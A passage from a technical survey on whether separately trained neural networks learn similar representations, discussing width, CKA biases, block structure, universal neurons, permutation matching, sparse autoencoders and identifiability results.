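Mathematicians are working towards such an explanation through propagation of chaos, the property that units which start out independent remain nearly independent as they interact. The results of Glasgow, Bruna and others for one hidden layer are part of this work. Training both layers can break the property if the weights grow exponentially, but Glasgow and Bruna show that the weights stay bounded if the loss falls fast enough. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) uses propagation of chaos to prove that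 the training dynamics of residual networks converge in a large-scale limit.

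## Do trained networks become more alike as they get wider?

Usually they do. In several experiments on image classifiers, wider networks trained from different seeds had more similar hidden layers. The main exception is networks that are very large for their dataset, where extra width can make some layers less alike. It is harder to tell whether width itself causes the agreement, because a wider network also has more parameters and is usually more accurate. Its representations may also change by a different amount during training unless the experimenter adjusts the learning rate.

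### The first comparisons

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The standard network had eleven convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels, and for each group they multiplied all the widths by a factor between 0.25 and 7. They compared the networks at the last of these layers, using a form of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations.

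The CCA distance between separate training runs was much smaller for wider networks. Wider networks were also more accurate, and the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested two explanations. The first was that large networks are more likely to contain the same small subnetwork with lucky initial weights. The second was the Gaussian process limit. If the units of a layer are draws from one Gaussian process, the distance between two runs should go to zero as the number of units grows.

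The second explanation doesn't fit the experiment's design well. Morcos and colleagues used a random subset of 128 channels from every network to keep the comparison fair across widths. If the units are independent draws from one distribution, 128 of them are the same kind of sample whether the layer has 512 units or 3,584. Averaging over more units in the last layer therefore can't explain why the distance fell. The cause could be the layers below, whose kernels should vary less between runs when they are wider, or a change in what the last layer learns.

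Accuracy could also explain the increase in similarity. In the last layer of an accurate classifier, images of the same class have similar activations, so any two accurate networks will look somewhat alike there. Accuracy rose with width, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The number of weights between hidden layers also grew about 784-fold from the narrowest network to the widest. The learning rate was the same at every width, but Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient, so a unit with more inputs can change more. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activations, offsets some of this, but the wide and narrow networks may still have trained in different regimes.

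Two other experiments by Morcos and colleagues suggest that such factors matter. In one, they trained two groups of networks of the same width, one on the true labels and the other on a single shuffled set of labels. Both groups reached almost zero training error. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled each other, while those trained on shuffled labels differed from each other as much as they differed from the first group. In the other experiment, 200 networks with the same architecture but various learning rates fell into five clusters, which matched the learning rates.

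Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width comparison with CKA, using ten networks on the CIFAR-10 test set. As width increased, the CKA between runs approached 1, levelling off at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. This order fits the theory, in which each layer adds its own random error to the errors from the layers below. CKA also matched corresponding layers across networks more reliably, with 99.3% accuracy compared with 11.1% for weighted CCA, which is about the accuracy of guessing in a ten-layer network.

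Kornblith and colleagues generally found that networks were more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network. This is hard to explain if the networks share the same underlying kernel and differ only by a random error that shrinks with width. A narrow network should then be closer to the widest one, which has almost no error, than to another narrow network with an error of its own. So width also changed what the networks learned on average. This could be a finite-width effect that all narrow runs share, or a result of how training scaled with width.

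### Scores that rise with width on their own

A CKA that approaches 1 in wide networks is also less informative than it seems, because chance similarity rises with width too. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices. When both have N inputs and P units, it reduces to

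chance CKA ≈ P/(P + N + 1)

With 1,000 inputs, this rises from 0.09 at 100 units to 0.91 at 10,000, matching the earlier calculation for two untrained ReLU networks with orthogonal inputs.

The match occurs because the limiting kernel contains no information about which input is which when all the inputs are equally dissimilar. Shuffling one network's inputs would therefore leave the score unchanged. The bias is smaller for real images because their activations vary mostly along a few directions.

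The first of two common corrections is to calibrate the score by shuffling. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeatedly shuffle the inputs of one network and recompute the score. They set a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero and rescale so that a perfect match still scores 1. The same procedure can correct for choosing the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates the scores of deep networks because they have more pairs. Some scores hardly need the correction. For example, if a score is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks share, its chance level with N inputs is k/(N − 1), whatever the width.

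The second correction is a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal of each kernel, where the bias arises. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of brain activity. Shuffling the recordings barely changed the ordinary CKA, but the debiased CKA fell to about zero, as it should. However, correcting only for the number of inputs can make the score too low when there are few units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular debiased estimator can be arbitrarily small even if the underlying representations match perfectly, and proposes an estimator that also corrects for the sampling of units.

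That second estimator could help in studying width. Two narrow networks can have different kernels because they learned different things, or because each has only a small sample of units from the same distribution. Standard CKA, debiased or not, does not separate these causes. A score that corrects for the number of units would be nearly constant across widths if sampling were the only cause.

Neither correction deals with similarity that comes from the inputs. Two images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in the first layer of ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding large independent noise to all the weights of a trained one. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the random networks had a CKA of 0.99,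 while a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. With so few images, part of both scores may be due to chance, but chance would not explain why the random pair scored higher.

Cui and colleagues then subtracted from each kernel the part that the similarity of the raw inputs could predict. The scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. In a larger test, they checked how often pairs of networks trained separately on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scored above the range for random networks. Halfway through the network, at most 28% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA, but all of them did with the corrected score. In the last four of the eight blocks, almost no pair did with either score.

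The right random baseline therefore depends on the question. Shuffling the inputs tests whether two networks have anything in common, but testing whether they learned it requires a comparison with untrained networks. Lazily trained networks would pass the first test and fail the second. Kornblith and colleagues ran the second test in a separate experiment and found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones than to each other. This shows that the networks had left the lazy regime and learned something in common, but not how much of the increase in similarity with width was due to learning.

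### Scaling the learning rate with width

Nikhil Vyas and colleagues removed one of the confounders in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They used μP at every width, so the amount of feature learning should not depend on the width. In most of the experiments the networks saw each training example only once, which avoids effects of memorisation. The width at which loss curves nearly coincided with those of wider networks depended on the task:

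| Dataset | Network | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | residual | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | residual | four passes, with heavily varied images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text from Wikipedia) | transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

The networks also agreed on individual cases. As width increased, the score for the correct answer on a given test image or missing word converged, and the average difference from the widest network shrank. The kernels of the hidden layers and, in transformers, the attention patterns converged in the same way.

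The best evidence that this agreement was learned comes from the pre-activations in a late part of the CIFAR-5m networks. Before training, their distribution over units was normal, as the Gaussian process limit predicts. After training, it was clearly not normal but had almost the same shape at every width, so the agreement can't be left over from initialisation. The wider networks all had nearly the same loss, so differences in accuracy can't explain the agreement either, but the number of parameters still grew with width.

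Vyas and colleagues averaged the kernels over several random starts before comparing them, which removes much of the variation between runs. The kernel comparison is therefore better evidence about differences between widths than about differences between seeds. They did measure how much the outputs varied between seeds, and found that the variance shrank in inverse proportion to the width.

On ImageNet and on text, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind. The longer the training, the wider a network had to be to keep up. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks reduces the effect of random differences between runs, but it closed only a small part of the gap, and a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. Narrow networks therefore share an error that does not depend on the seed. This would also explain why Kornblith and colleagues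 found networks of the same width so similar.

A study of the final NTKs on CIFAR-5m suggests that the shared error comes from the kernels' eigenvectors. The eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width, but the eigenvectors for narrow networks matched the task less well, so more of the task lay in directions that gradient descent learns slowly. Narrow networks thus learn a slightly worse measure of similarity, which is roughly the same across seeds.

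The networks appear to approach an infinite-width limit, but not at the predicted rate. The theory of small corrections to the feature-learning limit predicts that the loss approaches its limit like 1/n, where n is the width. Late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss did follow a power of the width, but the exponent depended on the task and was far from 1.

Networks agreed less when they trained on the same data repeatedly. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images, training error still varied with width and seed in the widest networks, though the differences on test images disappeared. With 50,000 images, half of them randomly labelled, large differences also remained on test images. Some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. As in Morcos and colleagues' shuffled-label experiment, networks differed most when they had to memorise.

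### A block of layers that differs between runs

The strongest evidence against convergence comes from networks with far more capacity than their dataset requires. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, some up to ten times the standard width and others up to 224 layers deep, with ten seeds for each design. They measured debiased CKA between every pair of layers, so the upward bias can't explain their results.

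In the largest networks, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. Nguyen and colleagues call this the block structure. It appeared for every seed, but the representation inside the block differed greatly between training runs. The layers outside the block were still fairly similar across runs, as were the corresponding layers of smaller networks without a block.

In networks with 38 layers, multiplying the width by ten raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 95.7%, but it also produced a block and reduced the agreement between training runs. The close link that Morcos and colleagues found between accuracy and similarity therefore does not always hold.

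The block depends on the network's capacity relative to the amount of data, not on width alone. Very deep networks of standard width also have one, and narrower networks develop one when trained on less of the dataset.

Inside the block, one direction of the activations accounts for most of their variance, and the layers pass it on almost unchanged. This has a large effect on CKA, which weights each direction by the variance it carries. Suppose two networks share ten directions, each with 2% of the variance, and each network also has one direction of its own with the remaining 80%. Their CKA is

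10 × 0.02² / (0.8² + 10 × 0.02²) = 0.006

even though they agree on ten of their eleven directions. If they instead share the large direction and disagree on the ten small ones, their CKA is 0.994. Murphy and colleagues cite related work by Davari and colleagues, who could change CKA almost at will by moving a subset of the inputs in activation space, without changing what the network did.

A few inputs produce the large direction. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same team found that most images had small components along it, but a minority had components many times larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another run of the same network. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of test images made the block disappear in all three runs the team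 examined, and in one run 1% was enough.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of colour with artificial images. They filled a whole image with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. A plain blue image activated the middle layers of the first network more strongly than the original photograph had, while a plain white one did not. In the second network, the white image had this effect and the blue one did not.

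So the blocks differ because the block in each run reflects a different simple property of the data. The outline of the block was visible after the first pass through the data, but the dominant images kept changing until much later. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to both the initial weights and the order of the training images.

This is a serious problem for the averaging argument. Averaging over more units removes differences that are independent from unit to unit, but all the units in a layer can respond to the same dominant images. Whether they respond to blue or white is then chosen at random once per run, like the coin flip in the earlier discussion of exchangeability, so adding units doesn't remove this difference between runs.

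The finding doesn't contradict the theorems about feature-learning limits, because the experiment didn't meet their conditions. Each seed presented the images in a different order, training went through the same small dataset 300 times, and the networks did not use μP. But people often train networks this way, so the theorems don't cover many networks used in practice. The result also resembles the fork described earlier, where a tiny initial difference determines which of two equally good solutions training reaches.

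This disagreement can be avoided, however. Nguyen and colleagues removed the block, without reducing accuracy, by adding a penalty whenever one direction carried more than 20% of a layer's variance. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network during training, also removed it, while starting from a pretrained network and using smaller batches generally reduced it. These changes also made representations more similar across runs. Varying the colours of the training images weakened the block too, as one would expect if background colour is a common cause. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks on small datasets and say further work is needed on settings such as language, where datasets are much larger and more varied.

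### Language models trained from several seeds

Training a large language model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides fifty training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The sizes differ in depth as well as width, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of width.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds of each size to study whether runs make the same predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For 4,662 tokens of text, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities from two runs, which is zero if the runs agree exactly. Training had four phases:

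- Up to about step 16, all runs gave nearly equal probability to every token and hardly changed.
- Up to about step 256, the runs became much more alike as they learned how common each token is.
- Up to about step 2,000, they moved apart again as they began to use the context.
- After that they slowly came back together, and larger models did so faster.

The smallest models hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started. All the models improved throughout, including in the third phase, so runs can improve while becoming less alike. Runs converged on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they ended up further apart than before training. Two runs can therefore agree closely on average and still differ on rare words.

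The faster convergence of larger models is consistent with the feature-learning limit, where the outputs no longer depend on the random initialization. But larger models also fit the data better, and two models that fit the data perfectly would have to make the same predictions on it. We also can't tell from the predictions whether the hidden layers agree, since different representations can produce the same output.

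There is less evidence about the hidden layers. *PolyPythias* used probes, small models trained to read linguistic information from a network's activations, and found that the stability of this information followed similar trajectories at every size. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs of one small model, each with a different seed. The large-scale structure was very similar in all four, but one part developed through different stages in different runs. The comparison covered only one model size, so it can't show whether width affects similarity.

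A third study suggests that larger models don't always agree more between seeds, even when they agree more between sizes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked how attention heads that attend to the previous token developed during training in models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters. Seeds of the smallest model formed a tight cluster, while seeds of the larger models were more spread out. Yet larger models of different sizes were more similar to each other than smaller ones were. The ratio of the distance between sizes to the spread within a size fell from 11.4 for the smallest model to 2.4 for the largest. These results concern only the timing of one kind of behaviour, so they can't show whether the kernels agree.

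The choice of score matters for language models too. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 different models rather than seeds of one model. They ranked the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 0.5% to the other. Two seeds of the same model may well be more alike, but a global score such as CKA would be a poor test of whether the same sentences are nearest neighbors in both.

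## Do individual neurons and features match between runs?

Usually only a minority of individual neurons and features match between runs. The infinite-width theory gives no reason to expect more, because it predicts that the activations of two runs agree only up to a rotation.

### Matching units in image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet from different random starts. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For each layer, Li and colleagues used the validation images to compute the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in another, then looked for the most correlated pairs.

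| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. So some units had almost exact counterparts, while others seemed to exist in only one network.

These figures come from a matching method that allows several units to share a partner. When Li and colleagues required one-to-one pairs, many units kept the same partner, but others ended up with a much worse one. The team suggests that this happens because networks use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, the sixth has to pair with an unrelated unit.

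Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. An average of 4.7 units gave a reasonable prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units therefore encode similar information in both networks even where single units don't match. The predictions were poor in the three deeper layers even with all the units, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why.

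### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of matching groups into a precise test. The test starts with all the units of a layer in both networks. It removes a unit if no weighted sum of the other network's remaining units reproduces its activations to within a relative error ε, and repeats this until there are no more units to remove. The score is the share of units that remain.

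They applied this to several convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five seeds each and a range of values for ε. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the shared images and labels. Even in those layers, they found almost no matches between single units or very small groups.

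This seems to contradict the high CKA scores between runs, but the two measures can disagree completely. Suppose two networks share ten directions, each with 6% of the variance. Each network also has 400 directions of its own, each with 0.1%. Their CKA is

10 × 0.06² / (10 × 0.06² + 400 × 0.001²) = 0.99

If every unit has the same mix, 40% of each unit's squared length lies in directions the other network lacks, so its relative error is √0.4, or about 0.63. With ε = 0.5, the test removes every unit and the score is zero. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned different representations or subspace matching measures similarity poorly.

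Later work suggests that a rotation captures most of the agreement between runs. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared vision networks using the best reordering of units, the best rotation and the best linear map. Between seeds, rotations aligned the activations nearly as well as arbitrary linear maps. Reordering did worse, but still clearly better than chance. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, a blog post about small ReLU networks, reports chance-level overlap between two seeds in raw coordinates and an overlap of 0.99 in early layers after a rotation. But shuffling the units would also give chance-level overlap in raw coordinates, so this comparison doesn't show whether the networks differ by more than a shuffle.

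Individual units can match between runs better than rotated mixtures of units do because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. For example, a ReLU unit can output zero for every input below some threshold, while a mixture of many such units usually responds a little to every input.

### Neurons shared between language models

In a language model, "neurons" usually means the units in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from different random seeds. Using 100 million tokens of text, they found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models. For a baseline, they repeated the search after mixing the other model's neurons with a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation.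 They called a neuron universal if its highest correlation, averaged over the four models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of 36,864 neurons passed, or about 1,530, so the smaller model had more universal neurons in total as well as a higher share. The two models differ in depth as well as width, but there is no sign here that unit matching improves with size.

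Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter, others to medical text or to a comma in the previous token. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active. The pre-activations of the other neurons had roughly the skew and kurtosis of a normal distribution, as expected for a sum of many small contributions.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. Counting slightly differently, by comparing two models at a time, they found that 4.7% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% at three quarters. The percentages depend heavily on the threshold, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the second figure to 11.3%. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Zeroing the outputs of universal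 neurons changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing those of other neurons, so the universal ones can matter more than their small share suggests.

### Could two runs be the same network with its units shuffled?

Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. Two runs with very different weights might therefore have produced the same network with its units in a different order.

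Averaging the weights of two runs is one way to check whether their neurons match. Suppose run A has two hidden units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights 1 and −1. Run B has the same units in the opposite order. Averaging the weights position by position gives two identical units with incoming weights (½, ½) and output weights of zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we swap B's units before averaging, the result is identical to A.

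The usual measure of failure is the loss barrier. For weights θ_A and θ_B and a loss L, it is the largest value, over α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)

Entezari and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that for most pairs of sufficiently wide trained networks, some reordering of the neurons removes the barrier. Without reordering, the barrier first rose and then fell as networks widened, and it grew quickly with depth. Their search method was not good enough to find the reorderings that the conjecture predicts.

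*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) used better search methods. One of them reorders the units of one layer at a time to make the two networks' weights as similar as possible, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes. The barrier shrank as the networks widened. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, it was still substantial at the standard width but practically vanished at 32 times that width. The paper also constructs a pair of networks that compute the same function but have a barrier under every reordering. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the result, and gradient descent must tend to find solutions that match.

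The barrier between two networks can be low even when their paired units match only moderately. If two paired units have correlation ρ and equal variance, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance. With ρ = 0.5 it keeps 75%, and the loss of signal builds up over the layers. Jordan and colleagues (2022) showed in *REPAIR* that rescaling the averaged units to restore their variance removes much of the remaining barrier, so part of the barrier comes from weakened signals.

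### Why reordering needs more units than rotation

Suppose k independent numbers describe what a unit responds to, and each of two runs draws its n units at random from the same smooth distribution. If we match the units one-to-one as closely as possible, the typical distance between paired units shrinks roughly like n^(−1/k) for k above 2, so halving it takes 2ᵏ times as many units. The difference between the two runs' kernels shrinks like 1/√n for any k.

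| Numbers describing a unit (k) | Extra width to halve the distance between partners | Extra width to halve the kernel difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4 times |
| 30 | about a billion times | 4 times |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ times | 4 times |

The activations after the best rotation can converge more slowly than the kernels, as in the rainbow theorem.

Entezari and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in theory. They proved that, for random networks with one hidden layer, some reordering of the neurons makes the averaged network behave as it should if the layer is wide enough. But the exponent in their bound is only about 1/(2d) for inputs with d entries, so the bound is useless for images, where d is large.

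Reordering may have worked at practical widths because trained units fall into a limited number of kinds instead of spreading smoothly over many dimensions. If there are K equally common kinds, a run with n independently drawn units lacks any given kind with probability of about e^(−n/K), regardless of the number of dimensions. That is 37% when there are as many units as kinds, and 5% when there are three times as many. This explanation also fits Li and colleagues' results, in which some units had near-perfect partners, others had none, and networks seemed to use different numbers of units to represent the same thing.

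### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Many researchers think that a network represents more concepts than it has units, with each concept as a direction in activation space that involves many units. They call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector a by a sum

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where M is usually much larger than the number of units. Training chooses the directions dᵢ, called features, and a rule for computing their strengths fᵢ from a. It rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the strengths at zero.

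Autoencoders should be better than single neurons for comparing runs, because rotations don't change their objective. If run B's activations are a rotation of run A's, rotating A's features gives an equally good autoencoder for B, and each feature keeps the same strength on every input. Runs with equal kernels therefore have the same sets of optimal features, up to that rotation.

Autoencoders don't reliably find the same features even within one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on a single layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of them. The network was the same, so all the disagreement came from the autoencoders. Autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active features were less consistent than those that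 penalise the total strength of the active features.

A likely reason is that many sets of features are about equally good. One autoencoder might split a feature for cars into features for red cars and blue cars, and another might split it into features for old cars and new ones.

This makes comparisons between networks hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that found significant alignment between the features of different language models. But if two autoencoders on the same network share 30% of their features, and two on separately trained networks share 25%, differences between the networks may account for very little of the disagreement. Experiments need both figures, as well as a comparison with untrained networks. Autoencoders can find interpretable features in untrained networks too, probably because the input data already have structure.

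### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because they thought single neurons were too muddled to study. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Several studies from 2026 challenge this view.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on what counts as one thing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper on another Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have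 several unrelated roles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model activates on two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do.

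An understandable neuron may have no match in another run, since neurons in different runs could have clear but different functions. Differences in measurement may also explain part of the gap between 90% and the few percent of universal neurons in GPT-2. The newer work focuses on strong activations, while correlation also counts weak ones. If two neurons' strong activations match and account for 40% of each neuron's variance, but the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation is only 0.4.

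Taken at face value, the new findings conflict with Gaussian weights. Under a single normal distribution, units are no more likely to follow one learned direction than to mix many. With 30 learned directions of equal variance, the direction with the most weight in a unit would typically account for only about a sixth of that unit's squared weight. The conflict is not certain, because Cammarata judges what a unit does mainly from its activations, and a unit with mixed weights might still have strong activations that look coherent. But Guth and colleagues had already found that the Gaussian model fails on ImageNet, where units specialise.

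The findings are compatible with a shared weight distribution of some other shape. A distribution with a separate cluster for each kind of unit lets each unit have a single role, and averages over its draws still converge. But the clusters may change with width. When Cammarata trained versions of one image network over a 300-fold range of sizes, small networks had a single unit for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate units for specific cars. If the number of kinds of unit grows as fast as the number of units, extra width won't make units easier to match, although the kernels could still converge.

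Size also affects how many neurons a model uses at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Combining more neurons for each prediction favours averaging, even if each neuron has a clear function.

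Specialised units could even make the kernels of different runs agree better than independently drawn units would. If every run had exactly one unit of each kind, the runs would differ only in the order of their units, so their kernels would be identical at any width. Such units would not be independent, because independent draws duplicate some kinds and miss others.

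## Does width cause the convergence, or do the data and the task?

Greater width makes training runs with the same setup agree more closely, but the data and the task largely determine which representations they converge on. Averaging over units explains agreement only between networks with the same architecture, data and training recipe. Researchers also find similar representations in networks that differ in at least one of these. Several explanations that don't rely on averaging cover such cases.

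### One model of the world

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and text as shadows of the same world.

Part of their evidence comes from 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. Models that did well on more image tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those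 of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 means identical neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures towards convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for a model that solves many tasks. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks also tend towards simple fits to the data, and this tendency may strengthen with size. Width matters here only as one way of making a model larger.

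Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each model observes every event in its own form, such as a picture or a sentence. The model learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best representation f then satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

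where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two events that occur together twice as often as chance, it is log 2, or 0.69. Replacing each event with a picture or a sentence doesn't change how often events occur together, so all models learn the same kernel, apart from the constant. Their representations therefore agree up to a rotation once they are centred.

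This argument assumes that observations and events match one to one. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. They expect the information shared by the two kinds of data to limit agreement.

### When only one representation is best

Identifiability theory asks whether the training objective itself leaves only one possible representation, up to simple changes of coordinates. Many classifiers and language models give label y a probability of the form

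p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the last hidden representation and g(y) is the vector of output weights for that label. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The log-odds of y against some reference label y₀ must then also be the same:

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If f(x) has M entries and M of the difference vectors are linearly independent, these equations imply that the same linear map takes f′(x) to f(x) for every input x. Roeder and colleagues proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). The map can stretch some directions more than others, so the two representations can have a CCA score of 1 and still have different kernels.

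The proof doesn't depend on the hidden layers' width or architecture, but it does need exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. They constructed pairs of classifiers whose Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the output vectors got longer, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations stayed at about 0.001. A confident classifier gives almost all the probability to one label, so the probabilities of the other labels hardly affect the divergence, although they contain much of the information about how the representation is arranged.

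Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary training. Two CIFAR-10 networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. The last representation had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for similar classes to be neighbours. The networks' predictions also differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1, so this example shows that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. It doesn't test whether networks with nearly equal predictions have similar representations.

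For earlier layers, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove that two models with the same optimal outputs have nearly the same representation up to a rotation and a shift. If the layers above change local distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the remaining error is at most proportional to

√(2L + L²)

The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so even mild stretching weakens the guarantee considerably. For two seeds of a 160-million-parameter language model, the best rotation left an average error of 15% of the representation's diameter, compared with 22% for the best reordering of units. For two ResNet-18 networks, the errors were 21% and 38%.

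### Noise in the training steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples, so the steps remain noisy even when the average loss is at its minimum. With a small learning rate η, SGD acts approximately as if it were minimising

average loss + η × average squared length of the gradient for one example

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) show that the second term can make different networks learn the same representation.

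For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with variance 1, and let a linear network learn the targets 4x₁ and x₂, each with the same amount of independent noise. Suppose its hidden layer is (r₁x₁, r₂x₂). Output weights of 4/r₁ and 1/r₂ fit the targets equally well for any nonzero r₁ and r₂, so many different kernels are possible. The average squared gradient is proportional to

r₁² + r₂² + (4/r₁)² + (1/r₂)²

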